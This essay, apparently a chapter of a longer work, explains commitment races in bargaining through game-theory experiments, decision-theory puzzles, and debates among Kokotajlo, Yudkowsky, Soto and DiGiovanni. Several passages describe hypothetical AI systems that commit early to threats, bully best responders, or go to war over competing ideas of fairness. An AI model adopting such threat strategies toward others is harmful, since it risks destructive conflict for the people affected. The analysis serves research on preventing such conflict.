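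Oddly, leaders with a perfect signal ended up committing less often than leaders whose signal was wrong one time in 100. Huck and Müller suspect that the students with the perfect signal got bored, since many of them switched away from committing without having had a bad experience. The envelopes may have kept the other students interested.

Huck and Müller suggest that the students may have learned to play van Damme and Hurkens's equilibrium. The leaders' choices in the final rounds are consistent with it, but the followers' choices fit less well. In that equilibrium, a follower who sees the signal for normal output should still cut back about half the time when errors are rare, and three eighths of the time when one signal in ten is false. Over all the rounds with unreliable signals, followers who saw that signal cut back in only 14 of 102 cases. When they saw the signal for expansion,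 they cut back about 12 times in 13. It looks more as if they treated the signal as true and gave their best response to it, which is also how Huck and Müller explain the leaders' success.

Five or ten rounds are too few to show what a population would learn over a much longer time, which was Oechssler and Schlag's question. But the experiment is strong evidence that a small chance of error doesn't remove the advantage of committing first between ordinary people. Followers would have to be both very sure of the leader and very sophisticated to ignore what they see. Agents that reason more like the players in Bagwell's argument are perhaps more likely to do that.

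### Paying to look

Observing the leader's choice may take the follower at least a little time or attention. In *The value of commitment in Stackelberg games with observation costs*, Vardy (2004) analysed a follower who can either incur a cost to see exactly what the leader has done or learn nothing. In every pure equilibrium, the leader's advantage disappears, however small the observation cost.

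The reason is much the same if the clerk never makes a mistake but charges 0.01 for each report. A follower who is certain what the leader will do has no reason to buy a report, and a leader who knows the follower won't buy one has no reason to expand.

A mixed equilibrium again restores the leader's advantage. In Bagwell's example, the leader expands 99 times in 100. The follower pays for a report half the time and otherwise cuts back without looking. A report would save the follower 1 whenever the leader has stayed normal, which happens one time in 100, so it is worth exactly the 0.01 it costs. The leader gets the full 5. If the price rises to 0.05, the leader expands 95 times in 100, but the follower still pays half the time, because that proportion keeps the leader indifferent between expanding and staying normal.

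*Learning to Make Strategic Moves* (Poulsen, 2007) describes an experiment in which John Morgan and Felix Vardy varied how much followers had to pay to see the leader's move. Followers looked less often when it cost more, which makes sense but contradicts the mixed equilibrium. Leaders kept their advantage when looking was cheap. As with the envelopes, commitment worked roughly as common sense would suggest, although players didn't follow the equilibrium that was supposed to explain why.

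*The Fragility of Commitment* extends the theoretical result to many standard games, including the usual models of firms that compete on quantity or on price. If the follower must give up a little to see the leader's choice, both sides end up with the payoffs they would get if that choice were invisible. But commitment regains its value if the players are only roughly rational, for instance if they sometimes make mistakes, but less often when a mistake would lower their payoff more. The follower then has a reason to check what the leader did, because the leader might have made a mistake.

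The value of commitment also depends on what the follower can pay to see. *The Value of Commitment in Contests and Tournaments when Observation is Costly* (Morgan and Vardy, 2005) compares two kinds of competition. In the first, the follower can pay to see how hard the leader worked but not how well the work turned out, and commitment loses its value entirely. In the second, the follower can pay to see how well the work turned out. A follower may be able to deduce the leader's effort without looking, but the result also depends on luck, which is harder to deduce.

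### Refusing to look

If a commitment works only when the other side learns of it, the other side may prefer not to know about it. Schelling's travelling seller, whom no letter could reach, had this advantage by accident, but a bargainer could also make itself unreachable on purpose.

A reader of Kokotajlo's post on commitment races objected that if an agent gives in because it has seen the other's commitment, it could protect itself by wearing a blindfold. Kokotajlo replied that putting on a blindfold is itself a commitment.

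His reply seems right, because the blindfold works only under the same conditions as throwing away the wheel. Suppose B still has a steering wheel but visibly puts on a blindfold before A has done anything. A gains nothing by throwing away the wheel if B can't see it happen, so they play the ordinary game, where the mixed equilibrium gives B more than the 1 that B would get after seeing A commit.

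If A has already thrown the wheel away, the blindfold comes too late and makes a crash more likely. If A doesn't notice the blindfold, A may throw the wheel away, believing that B will see and swerve. B must also be unable to peek. Once A has chosen, seeing the choice can only help B, so A has no reason to believe B will keep on a blindfold that B can lift.

Blindfolds therefore don't end the race to be first, though they may make it less dangerous. Two drivers who both throw away their steering wheels will crash, but two who both put on blindfolds are only back where they started. However, blindfolded drivers can't respond to anything else on the road either. B won't notice if A's car has stalled, or if A has decided to swerve after all.

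Poulsen tested whether people would choose to be ignorant in this way. He ran several versions of a bargaining game with 254 students in Copenhagen. In each of 15 rounds, player A demanded a share of 100 points and then player B did the same. If the demands totaled more than 100, both got nothing. If B sees A's demand, B is in the same weak position as the responder in the ultimatum game and should settle for what is left. If B hasn't seen it, B has no more reason to give way than A does, and both are likely to ask for 50.

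In one version, B chose in advance whether to see A's demand, and A learned of this choice before making the demand. At first, more than 60% of the Bs chose to look. By the end, fewer than 15% did. When B refused to look, A asked for exactly 50 in 343 of 382 cases, and for more than 50 in only 5. In another version, B made the same choice in secret. B's average earnings in points differed greatly between the two versions.

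| | B looked | B refused to look |
|---|---|---|
| A knew B's choice | 31 | 46 |
| A didn't know B's choice | 34 | 21 |

Secret ignorance was worse for B than looking because it couldn't change what A did. A still asked for about 60 on average, while B asked for about 49 without knowing A's demand, so they often ended up with nothing. Visible ignorance helped B and barely hurt A, because pairs reached agreement in 93% of cases when B had refused to look, compared with 76% when B had chosen to look.

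Poulsen thinks the students were slow to learn this because more information is usually good in everyday life. Poulsen and Roos (2010), in *Do people make strategic commitments?*, also found that people learned to avoid the information only after a long time. The game was a favourable setting for avoiding it, since an even split was an obvious demand for both players to make without it, whereas two blindfolded drivers have no such obvious choice.

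Poulsen also describes an ultimatum game experiment he ran with Jonathan Tan. The responder committed to the minimum offer she would accept, and at the same time the proposer decided whether to see that minimum before making his offer. She didn't know his decision when she chose, so refusing to look couldn't influence her, and a proposer who cared only about money should have looked. Many refused and offered half. Of those who looked, many still wouldn't give most of the money to a responder who had committed to demanding it. Responders demanded more when the proposer could look, but the increase was much smaller than the theory predicts. Poulsen attributes this to responders correctly expecting proposers to care about fairness.

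In all these experiments, a player could stay ignorant of the other side's commitment by refusing to look. If B can work out A's commitment by thinking about how A reasons, B would also have to stop thinking about A.

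## Speed of thought and the order of commitments

An agent that can predict its opponent may learn of a commitment without observing it, perhaps before the opponent has made it. AI systems that can read or simulate one another might often learn of commitments this way. For such systems, which commitment counts as first depends little on when each was made, and an agent may have a reason to think less, to avoid predicting its opponent's commitment.

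### Three kinds of speed

An agent can be fast in at least three ways. It can act sooner by the clock, predict the other agent sooner, or spend less time deliberating before it commits. These kinds of speed affect a bargain differently and can work against each other.

Suppose A and B are dividing $10. Each sends a written demand to a referee, who opens both on Friday and pays out only if they total $10 or less. A always writes its demand on Friday morning and always asks for $9. B knows this, so on Monday it sends in a demand for $1, since asking for more would get it nothing. A has the first mover's advantage even though B acted four days earlier, because B based its demand on what A would ask for, while A would have asked for $9 whatever B did.

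Now suppose A is a best responder and the referee lets A see B's form before A fills in its own. B can then ask for $9 on Monday, and A will settle for $1. B predicts A equally well in both cases, but B gains from the prediction only when A will react to what B does.

Kokotajlo makes the same point in *The Commitment Races problem*, where he says clock time is only a helpful metaphor. He imagines each agent learning about the others along its own subjective timeline and, at each moment, submitting to the commitments it has learned about so far. So the first to commit is the agent that fixes its demand before it learns of the other's. Clock time matters only because it often determines which agent learns of the other's demand before fixing its own.

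One of two commitments comes earlier in time unless they tie, but both sides can be first in the order of learning, meaning that each commits before learning of the other's commitment. This happened when the house buyer's and seller's letters crossed in the post. Two agents can't both be second by simulating each other in full, because A would have to simulate B simulating A, and so on without end. At least one of them has to decide without knowing what the other will do.

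A fast computer can commit early without thinking less. If it thinks a thousand times faster than a human negotiator, it can do six weeks of human thinking in an hour and still send its demand first. Against an equally fast rival, it must choose between thinking longer and committing sooner.

### How a simple program beats a clever one

Being good at prediction can even be a handicap. Suppose A and B both leave their demands to programs. A's program is one line long and asks for $9. B's is a powerful system that can read A's program and gives the best response to it. The bargain then goes like this:

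1. B's system reads A's program and sees that it will ask for $9 whatever happens.
2. B's system works out that it will get $1 by asking for $1 and nothing by asking for more.
3. It asks for $1.
4. A's program asks for $9 and gets it, without knowing anything about B.

If B's system couldn't read A's program, it might well ask for $5, as most people do in games like this. The two demands would then conflict, and A's program would get nothing. A's high demand therefore works only against an opponent able to predict that the program won't lower it.

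Whether a program earns more by asking for $9 than for $5 depends on its opponents. Suppose that a fraction s of them can read the program and give the best response, while the rest ask for $5. Asking for $9 earns 9s dollars on average, whereas always asking for $5 earns $5, so the greedy program does better when s is above 5/9. As opponents get better at predicting the program, its owner has more reason to keep it greedy and crude. A crude program is also easy to predict. A system that weighs everything it knows before naming a price may be too complicated for B to simulate, and B would then not know the demand in time to give way to it.

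### A puzzle about computing power

Decision theorists call a puzzle of the same form "agent simulates predictor". It is a variant of Newcomb's problem, in which you can take either a closed box or both the closed box and an open one containing $1,000. A predictor has put $1 million in the closed box if it expects you to take only that box, and nothing if it expects you to take both. If the predictor is good, people who take only the closed box usually end up rich. But the contents are fixed before you choose, so taking both boxes always gets you $1,000 more than taking only the closed one.

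In the variant, the agent has more computing power than the predictor and can simulate it, so the agent knows whether the closed box is full. Whatever it finds, it does better by taking both boxes. The predictor can't simulate the agent, but it can work out by general reasoning that such an agent will take both. It therefore leaves the closed box empty, and the agent gets $1,000.

The post *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* quotes Gary Drescher's statement of the puzzle and works through two formal versions of it. In both, the agent and the predictor are programs that search for mathematical proofs. One program uses the standard axioms of arithmetic. The other has less computing power but uses a stronger system that can prove those axioms sound.

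An agent with the stronger axioms can't run the predictor's whole calculation, but it can prove that the predictor will predict its choice correctly. It concludes that the closed box will contain $1 million if it takes only that box, so it does and gets the money.

If the two programs swap roles, the agent has enough computing power to run the predictor to the end. Once it has the answer, it can prove that taking both boxes pays more, so it takes both. The predictor proves in advance that this will happen and leaves the closed box empty. The agent therefore gets $1,000 instead of the $1 million it would get if it could only trust the predictor and not check it.

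A commenter pointed out that the second agent's axioms are too weak to prove that the predictor's axioms are consistent. Without proof that the predictor is reliable, the agent may be right to take both boxes, and its trouble may be partly that it can't trust the predictor. Even so, its extra computing power doesn't help, because the agent learns a fact, treats it as settled and gives the best response, just as B's system did after reading A's program.

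### Should the weaker reasoner win?

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks something must have gone wrong with an argument that ends this way. He says he began work on his own decision theory because he doubted that two perfectly rational agents, each knowing all about the other, would have to betray each other in the Prisoner's Dilemma. He suggested, in a discussion under Kokotajlo's post, that people should be equally suspicious of the idea that whoever moves first walks away with $9, especially if it implies that the agent with less computing power should win. (His own answer involves sometimes refusing unfair demands, which is the subject of the next section.)

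Wei Dai was less sure that a good solution exists. He had been thinking about the problem on and off since 2009 without getting far, and he couldn't see how to turn Yudkowsky's answer for one game into a general way of making decisions. Yudkowsky agreed that there was a basic structural problem he didn't know how to resolve. He said he had been describing what a solution should look like and wasn't claiming to have derived one.

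Kokotajlo accepted that agents that deserve to be called rational would probably cope with commitment races, but he worries about the agents people will actually build. Under standard accounts of rationality, an agent should give the best response to what others do, and this works well for an agent acting alone. An AI system might therefore start out as a best responder and be thinking about commitment races before it can become anything more sophisticated.

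The doubt seems reasonable, but if B's system is a best responder, each step that leads it to accept $1 is correct. So if the conclusion is wrong about highly intelligent agents, it must be because they wouldn't be best responders.

### What it costs to hurry

An agent that commits before it has thought much may be making a mistake, and how much this matters depends largely on how bad a crash would be. Suppose a driver in Chicken can commit now, with a 70% chance that the other driver swerves and a 30% chance of a crash. Alternatively, the driver can take some time to learn about the other. There is then a 50% chance that the other driver commits in the meantime, which leaves a payoff of 1. Otherwise the driver commits with better information and has a 95% chance of success. The expected payoffs are:

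- from committing now, 0.7 × 4 + 0.3c
- from waiting, 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (0.95 × 4 + 0.05c)

| | c = 0 | c = −10 |
|---|---|---|
| Commit now | 2.8 | −0.2 |
| Think first | 2.4 | 2.15 |

Thinking first raises the chance of success by 25 percentage points, and succeeding instead of crashing is worth 4 − c, so the better information is worth 1 when c is 0 and 3.5 when c is −10. But thinking also sometimes lets the other driver commit first, which loses an average of 1.4 when c is 0 and 1.15 when c is −10. Committing without thinking first is therefore better when a crash is only the worst outcome in the table (c = 0), and much worse when a crash is a disaster (c = −10). The two are equally good when c is about −1.45.

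When c is 0, waiting is better if the chance of being pre-empted is below about 36%. When c is −10, waiting is better even if the other driver is certain to commit in the meantime, because giving way yields 1 and committing now yields −0.2 on average.

A driver that hasn't thought much may not know how bad a crash would be. If the crash payoff c could be either 0 or −10, it should commit now only if it puts the chance of −10 below about 15%. Committing now when c is −10 leaves it 2.35 worse off than waiting would, while waiting when c is 0 leaves it only 0.4 worse off than committing now would.

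The 70% and the 50% in the example depend on the other driver, who may be doing the same calculation, but the example treats them as fixed. If c is 0 and both drivers decide to commit now, they crash every time, so neither had a 70% chance of success. Finding probabilities that are consistent with what both drivers do requires the kind of equilibrium calculation used earlier for pre-emption games and for drivers who can commit or wait.

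The example also assumes that a driver can estimate these chances accurately before doing the thinking that would help it do so. When c is 0, haste has no advantage if the true chance of success is 60% instead of 70%. Thinking might also turn up something better than an improved chance of winning, such as a way for both drivers to swerve and get 3. The example leaves out this possibility and the risk that a hasty commitment will bind the driver in later games against other people.

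### Policies chosen in advance

*Updateless agents*, which stick to the policy that looked best from an earlier standpoint, seem able to think for as long as they like and still keep the benefits of an early commitment. They would then avoid the drawbacks of committing in haste.

Martín Soto (2024) gives the standard example in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*. Somebody tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he asks you for $100. If it lands tails, he gives you $1,000, but only if you would have paid him after heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth an average of $450 to you. Once you have seen heads, paying only loses you $100, so an ordinary agent refuses. An updateless agent pays without needing a contract to make it do so.

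In a bargain, an updateless agent can hear a threat and still carry on with its policy. Kokotajlo compares becoming updateless to making many commitments at once, and how good those commitments are depends on the agent's beliefs when it makes them. If it starts out believing that others will predict its demands and give in, its best policy is to bully them, but if it believes that others have already committed to demands of their own, its best policy may be to submit.

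The agent may also have to choose its policy before it has done some of its thinking. Soto replaces the coin with the question of whether the trillionth digit of pi is odd or even. An agent that works out the digit before choosing a policy may find that it has lost, and then it has no reason to pay. Predicting what an opponent's program will do is also a calculation, so to keep the benefit of an early commitment, the agent has to choose its policy before it has finished thinking about its opponent.

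Abram Demski proposed a way to do this in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017). His agent thinks for a short time, chooses a policy and then thinks for much longer about how to apply it. In the puzzle about the boxes, suppose the agent chooses its policy after one second, the predictor thinks for a minute and the agent thinks for an hour in total. After one second, the agent doesn't yet know whether the closed box is full, but it can tell that the predictor has time to reproduce that first second of thought and find out which policy the agent chose. So it adopts a policy of taking only the closed box, and the predictor fills it. If the agent had waited ten minutes to choose, it would already have known what was in the box and would have taken both boxes.

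Demski called this a "dirty hack", but one that solves several puzzles. The agent has to think long enough to have sensible beliefs, but not so long that it learns the fact it would be better off ignoring. He offered no principled way to choose when to stop, and thought it would be surprising if one existed. One second of thought might be enough for the puzzle about the boxes but far too little for an important negotiation.

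When two such agents bargain, each wants to choose its policy first, so that the other has to respond to it. Soto quotes Demski's description of the result as "a race to make the most uninformed decision".

### Learning without giving way

Soto described an agent that hurriedly commits to aggression because it fears what it might learn by thinking further. Yudkowsky objected that an updateless agent doesn't work this way. He argued that for such an agent, learning just means responding to new information as its past self would have wanted, and "you should never need to remain ignorant of anything".

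Soto agreed, and said that the fear was only an illustration. The agent can learn whatever it likes, but it has to decide in advance which facts its actions will depend on. An agent that responds to what its opponent does can avoid a crash but can be exploited, while one that ignores its opponent can't be exploited this way but can crash. Soto argues that no rule for making this choice is right for every set of starting beliefs, so agents with different beliefs may choose policies that clash.

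In Chicken, this can end badly even when both agents have the same beliefs. Suppose two updateless drivers are each 80% sure that the other is a best responder who will predict their policy, and 20% sure that the other will drive straight regardless. A policy of always driving straight is worth 3.2 if the crash payoff c is 0, and 1.2 if c is −10. A policy of swerving for anyone who has committed is worth only 1, because both kinds of opponent will drive straight against it. So both drivers adopt the policy of always driving straight, and they crash. Being able to read each other's policies in full beforehand doesn't help, because neither policy depends on what the driver reads.

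An agent might learn everything first and then decide which information to use. If that decision depends on everything the agent has learned, the opponent can influence the decision. Otherwise, the agent is following a policy it chose in advance. Soto thinks the same choice comes up again at each level.

A commenter suggested a compromise in which an agent responds to what it works out by thinking but follows its earlier policy when it observes something new. It would pay after the coin toss but not after calculating the digit of pi. It would never have a reason to avoid thinking, so there should be no race to think less.

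Soto replied that philosophers have long doubted that there is a sharp line between what we work out and what we observe, although he allowed that this might not matter in practice. His more serious worry was that other agents might not follow the same rule, and might exploit those that did. The one-line program that demands $9 could do this, because an agent that responds to whatever it works out will work out that the program can't change, and will accept $1. The commenter was willing to give up some gains of this kind in return for a rule that never discourages clear thinking. That may well be a reasonable choice, but it doesn't remove the trade-off.

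Soto argues that even a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than any human, may not find a way around this, because some tasks don't get easier as everyone gets smarter. A better Go player finds it easier to beat a human, but no easier to beat a copy of itself. Similarly, smarter bargainers can think of better ways to cooperate, but also of better ways to get a little more than their share.

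The analogy has limits, because Go is zero-sum, while both sides of a bargain want to avoid a breakdown. Soto accepts that the ability to cooperate might grow faster than the ability to cheat, but says that this needs its own argument. He also thinks that nearly all deliberation is probably safe in practice, but he is unsure whether every powerful agent will discover this before it commits to something.

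### Agents that think alike

A 2009 remark by Wei Dai, which he raised again under Kokotajlo's post, suggests a possible way out. An agent that thinks less in order to commit first should consider that its opponent may be reasoning the same way. If the two decisions are correlated, choosing to hurry makes it more likely that its opponent will hurry too.

The argument is strongest for exact copies. If A and B run the same program in the same situation, both will commit or both will wait. Waiting is then clearly better for A, because committing gets it a payoff of c, while waiting gets it the 2 or 2.83 it can expect from the ordinary game.

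A weaker correlation can also be enough. Suppose B reasons in the same way as A and so makes the same choice with probability k, and otherwise waits. Committing is then worth 4(1 − k) + ck to A. When c is 0, A should wait if k is more than 1/2. When c is −10, A should wait if k is more than 1/7.

This will persuade only an agent that treats such correlations as reasons to act. A decision theorist who cares only about what an action causes would say that A's choice has no effect on B's, even if the two agents are copies, and that A should just consider what B is likely to do. Under Yudkowsky's *timeless decision theory*, which Dai had in mind, an agent should choose as though it were deciding for everyone who runs the same reasoning.

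Even for agents of that kind, it is hard to know how strong the correlation is. Systems from different companies might reason very differently about when to stop thinking. An agent also can't settle the question by studying its opponent closely, because it may learn what it hoped not to know until it had committed. Dai thought arguments from this correlation could "potentially" offer a way out of the race, but he disliked the idea of people using them to decide how long an AI system should think before it commits. He would rather build systems that could work out such questions for themselves.

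### Leaving adversaries until later

Kokotajlo has suggested that an agent might be able to keep thinking if it chooses its subjects carefully. It would continue learning about the world and about cooperation in general, but put off thinking in detail about what particular hostile agents might commit to until it had found and adopted a good way of bargaining. It could then think about them safely. The only early commitment it would need to make is a modest one, to postpone that topic.

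This could help with Kokotajlo's example of two AI systems that go to war over what counts as bullying. Either system could have learned that the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions both have sensible defenders without learning which one its future opponent would choose. It might then have adopted a rule that tolerated both.

It is hard for an agent to know where the dangerous topic begins. Soto points out that an agent can learn something about its opponents just by considering the basic incentives in a game. Somebody who understands Chicken already knows that a stranger might have thrown away the steering wheel. To avoid thinking about adversaries, an agent needs a rough idea of what they might do, and a good predictor may be able to work out the rest from that. Soto still thinks that agents may learn to recognise some areas of thought as usually safe, which would be enough to make Kokotajlo's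 proposal useful.

Putting off these thoughts protects an agent against only some opponents. If A would make a threat only because it predicts that B will give in, B benefits from adopting a policy of resisting before it thinks about A. But if A has already committed to demanding $9 without considering B at all, B's ignorance doesn't change the demand, and a policy of insisting on $5 will leave both with nothing. While B avoids thinking about A, it can't tell which kind of opponent A is.

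### The case for taking one's time

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a post from April 2025, considered civilisations too far apart to communicate, which could bargain only by simulating each other. It argued that a superintelligence in this position would have no reason to rush, because it need not learn about another civilisation until it chooses to simulate it. Kokotajlo, by contrast, thinks the pressure to commit is especially intense in such cases, because others may be watching an agent's thoughts as it has them.

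According to the post, an agent only has to commit before it reads the other side's commitment and before its own reasoning becomes too long for the other side to simulate. Neither deadline is urgent, so a superintelligence could think for a very long time, commit to something reasonable, and only then look at what the other side had done.

Two civilisations that do this may still ask for slightly too much. The post therefore proposed mild penalties that grow with the overlap between their demands. If both sides demand 51% of a pie, each destroys a little of the other's share, and both end up with 47%. They lose 6% of the pie between them instead of going to war over the extra 2%.

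The post also argued that very simple agents that can't change their demands, which it compared to rocks with ultimatums, pose little threat. A real rock has no power, and if a clever agent makes itself like a rock, the others can refuse to look at it until they have made their own commitments.

The writer soon became less confident. A day after posting, they added a note at the top giving the solution a 75% chance of working, because an agent might accidentally form an accurate picture of the other side while deciding what to commit to. Three days later, they added another note reporting a "potentially fatal flaw".

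Suppose B plans to resist all ultimatums. B could do better by adding an exception: it gives in to a rock that committed without knowing about the exception. This lets B avoid a pointless fight with such a rock. It also shouldn't encourage anyone to become a rock, because an agent that commits to exploit the exception doesn't qualify for it.

But if careful agents all reason like this, agents that commit without thinking about how others will respond get what they demand. An agent that has already thought about those responses can no longer commit in this way, so it would have done better to commit sooner. Agents therefore have a reason to race again, even though they face no deadline in clock time.

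The exception works only if B can tell a rock that committed in ignorance from one that a clever agent built to look ignorant. If B can't, giving in to rocks will encourage people to make more of them. A commenter argued that B should therefore suspect every rock and treat its demand as the work of whoever might have made it. The writer thought this might better explain why agents would end up with fair terms, but became less certain that they would.

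## Opponents who refuse to give way

In most of these examples, learning about a commitment harms the responder only because the responder then gives way. If others knew that an agent would refuse to give way, they would gain nothing by committing against it, and it could learn whatever it liked. The philosopher Derek Parfit described people like this, and what can go wrong for them, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984).

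### Parfit's island

Like Dixit and colleagues, Parfit calls something a threat only if carrying it out would be worse for both sides. If it would be worse only for the other side, he calls it a warning. A *threat-fulfiller* always carries out his threats, even though he knows he will suffer for it. Apart from this, he never does what he believes will be worse for him, so he makes only threats he expects to profit from.

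Parfit assumes that everyone is *transparent*, meaning that others can see what they are disposed to do. Threats are then credible and observable. A threat-fulfiller surrounded by best responders can demand the largest share of anything they produce together. He can even make them his slaves by threatening to destroy everyone, including himself.

An agent can protect himself against a threat-fulfiller by becoming a *threat-ignorer*, who ignores threats even when he knows that this will be worse for him. A threat-fulfiller who sees this will leave him alone, because the threat would fail and the threat-fulfiller would then have to carry it out.

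Parfit imagines two people on a desert island. One is a threat-fulfiller with a bomb that could blow up the island, and he uses it to make the other work for him. Killing him wouldn't help, because the bomb explodes unless he regularly dials a secret number. But the slave can free himself by visibly becoming a threat-ignorer. He runs a small risk that the master will threaten him again anyway. The master has left him a life only just worth living, so he has little to lose. (A less greedy master would be safer, since his slave would have more to lose by resisting.)

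The slave makes the change and is free. Then one day the master forgets about the change, sees a coconut the other man has picked, and repeats his old threat to get it. The other man refuses, and the master blows them both up.

Parfit concludes that it was rational for the man to become a threat-ignorer but irrational for him to refuse to hand over the coconut, a refusal that was disastrous for him and better for nobody. An act isn't rational merely because it comes from a disposition that was worth acquiring.

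Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Economists* says that someone known for refusing unfair offers has a reputation for following a systematic and rational policy, where economists might see a reputation for useful irrationality. In logical decision theories, a family that includes Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory, an agent chooses by taking into account that others may have predicted its reasoning.

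The outcome of the bargain depends on whether the threatener knows about the refusal in time and acts on that knowledge, not on whose definition of "rational" is right. If the threatener forgets, miscalculates or has already committed to carrying out the threat, an agent that never gives way suffers the full harm.

### Refusing some of the time

Yudkowsky has proposed a cheaper way to resist. The Arbital page *Ultimatum Game* explains it for two players who are dividing $10.

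Suppose B thinks that $5 each is fair, and A demands $6. If B agreed with probability 5/6, A would expect 6 × 5/6 = $5, the same as from asking for $5. B therefore agrees slightly less often, so that A does slightly worse by asking for $6. If B agrees 83% of the time, A expects $4.98 and B expects $3.32.

For any other demand, B divides the $5 it considers A's fair share by the amount A demanded, and agrees with a probability just below the result. So if A asks for more than $5, it always gets slightly less than $5 on average.

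| A's demand | B agrees a little less often than | B's expected payoff | B's payoff from always agreeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6 | 83% | about $3.33 | $4 |
| $7 | 71% | about $2.14 | $3 |
| $8 | 63% | about $1.25 | $2 |
| $9 | 56% | about $0.56 | $1 |

Compared with giving in, the rule costs B at most about 86 cents on average, when A demands about $7. Refusing every unfair demand would cost B $4 when A demands $6, and it would deter A more strongly than necessary. *Probabilistic Negotiation* quotes Yudkowsky's reason for not trying to destroy everything the other side hoped to gain, which is that an unfair offer "could be an honest mistake".

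When it is time to refuse, B would still be better off taking the $4. So B isn't a best responder, and the rule is a kind of commitment. It deters A only if A expects B to follow it. Kokotajlo accepted this reasoning when Yudkowsky put it to him, but pointed out that such an agent falls outside his narrow definition of a consequentialist, and that he had claimed only that commitment races happen between agents that fit it. An agent that follows the rule is a counterexample to the broader claim that any capable agent must give way to whoever commits first.

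The rule can also apply to a machine that can't change its response. Suppose a robot is programmed to reject every offer below $9. *Ultimatum Game* recommends offering it $9 at most 55% of the time if somebody designed the robot, because the designer could otherwise profit by building more. But a farmer shouldn't turn down a harvest that is less than a fair return, because refusing it won't increase the field's yield.

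An earlier version did not use randomness. *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (Yudkowsky, 2013) considers two programs that can read each other's code and play four rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each gets 12 in total if both always cooperate, and 8 if both always defect. Suppose the other program insists on defecting once while yours cooperates every time, which would give it 14 and yours 9. Yudkowsky would refuse, because agents that knew he would accept would never offer him anything better. But he would accept a deal that gave him 10 and the other program 11. Although he would consider this unfair, the other program would get less than the 12 it could have got from a fair deal, so it would have no reason to make unfair demands.

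Both versions waste something. *Ultimatum Game* presents the rule as a response to Stuart Armstrong's proof that no method of bargaining can both capture all the available gains and remove every incentive to lie about what you want. Yudkowsky was trying to waste as little as possible while keeping the incentives right.

Armstrong suggested a less wasteful alternative, in which each side gets what the other considers fair for it. If A thinks $6 for itself and $4 for B is fair, and B thinks $5 each is fair, then A gets $5 and B gets $4. They waste $1, compared with an average of about $1.67 under Yudkowsky's rule. But in Armstrong's scheme, A gets $5 whether it claims $6 or $9 as its fair share, and a claim of $9 leaves B with only $1. Commenters pointed out that each side could therefore hurt the other, or threaten to, at no cost to itself. Even a tiny penalty for asking too much removes this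 problem for agents that would otherwise be indifferent.

### When refusing isn't enough to deter

A refusal deters A only if it leaves A worse off. Yudkowsky warned in the 2013 post that an agent must take into account what else the other side could do. Suppose that after B refuses, A can make the same demand of a second responder who also follows the rule. A then gets a deal 35 times in 36 and expects about $5.83, more than the fair $5. To prevent this, each responder would have to agree only about 59% of the time.

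Something similar happens in Chicken. Suppose B considers it fair for both drivers to swerve and get 3 each, but A throws away its steering wheel. If B swerves with probability y, A expects

4y + c(1 − y).

If c is 0, this equals 3 when y is 3/4, and B's expected payoff is then 0.75. If c is −10, it equals 3 when y is 13/14, and B's expected payoff is about 0.21. B would get 1 by always swerving and c by never swerving.

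These probabilities deter A only if A can count on getting 3 by behaving well. If the alternative is the mixed equilibrium, where A expects 2 or about 2.83, A still gains by throwing away the wheel. To deter A in that case, B must refuse more often or find a way to bind both drivers to swerve. Splitting money is easier because A can be fairly sure that B will accept an offer of $5.

### Whose idea of fairness?

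Anthony DiGiovanni, an AI safety researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, objected to Yudkowsky's argument in the discussion under Kokotajlo's post. An even split is an obvious choice when two sides are in the same position, but otherwise several outcomes can each look fair, and nothing guarantees that both sides will pick the same one.

In the earlier example of two AI systems sharing a computer, system A thinks it should have 8 of the 12 hours, and system B thinks each should have 6. If A makes its demand first and B follows the rule, B agrees slightly less than three quarters of the time, so A expects about 6 hours and B about 3. That is much better than the all-out war in Kokotajlo's story, but negotiations still break down about a quarter of the time, even though neither system is trying to exploit the other.

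DiGiovanni also objects that B's rule assumes A will adapt to B, since the rule works by giving A a reason to demand less. But B has decided not to adapt to A, because adapting would weaken its bargaining power. A may have reasoned the same way and bound itself to demanding $6 before it knew anything about B. Then B's refusals don't change A's demand, and both sometimes end up with nothing.

DiGiovanni developed this argument further in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023). A conflict leaves both sides worse off than some agreement would have, but an agent that doesn't know what the other will do may still find the risk worth taking. He doesn't expect aggressive demands to be the norm, since more kinds of agents will accept a fair demand than an unfair one. He also thinks smart agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict overall, but he finds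 the usual arguments for expecting this too confident.

Martín Soto made a similar point in the discussion with an example in which A responds to the rule itself. A announces that it will demand $6 from anyone who always gives in, but $9 from anyone who follows Yudkowsky's rule. If B follows the rule, A expects almost $5 from either demand, so punishing B costs A almost nothing. But the punishment reduces B's expected payoff to about 56 cents, when B could have had $4 by always giving in. A is now using B's own strategy of trying to change the other side's policy.

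B can make punishing it more expensive for A by refusing large demands more often. If B agreed to a demand of $9 only a third of the time, A would get $3 on average and lose $2 by punishing B. But if A has already committed to the punishment, refusing more often will also make B lose more.

Yudkowsky replied that superintelligences wouldn't compete to reason one level above each other. He expects sufficiently smart agents to bargain in a way that gives neither any reason to try. If he met an opponent who did try, he would refuse every offer below $9, however sophisticated the opponent's reasoning was.

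Soto agreed that a superintelligence could do this, but saw no reason to think that most would. The idea that nobody should profit by being more sophisticated is a view about fairness that other agents may not share. An agent that expects others to predict it and give in will still want to be stubborn. Soto added that refusing also hurts the agent that refuses.

DiGiovanni suggested that the disagreement might come down to whether all superintelligent agents will end up making decisions the same way, and will expect each other to. He thinks there is a substantial chance they won't. Well-informed people still disagree about what counts as winning in the standard puzzles of decision theory.

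Kokotajlo has proposed building resistance to exploitation into an AI system. The system would choose the action with the best expected results, excluding any that a built-in detector recognised as letting the system be exploited. He noted that an adversary might find a kind of exploitation that the detector missed, or that the detector might be so clumsy that it ruined good deals. DiGiovanni objected that the constraint protects the system only from opponents that adapt to it. Kokotajlo answered that nobody can exploit a rock, in the sense of profiting from threats against it. The system might still meet agents that had already committed to hurting anyone who refused them, and then it would suffer without being exploited. They more or less agreed on this, but still disputed how common such agents would be.

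### How many have to yield?

By the earlier calculation, a first mover in Chicken does better than in the mixed equilibrium only if the other driver swerves more than half the time when c is 0, or more than 11 times in 12 when c is −10. If some drivers always yield to a commitment and the rest never do, committing against strangers is better only if the proportion who yield exceeds the same thresholds.

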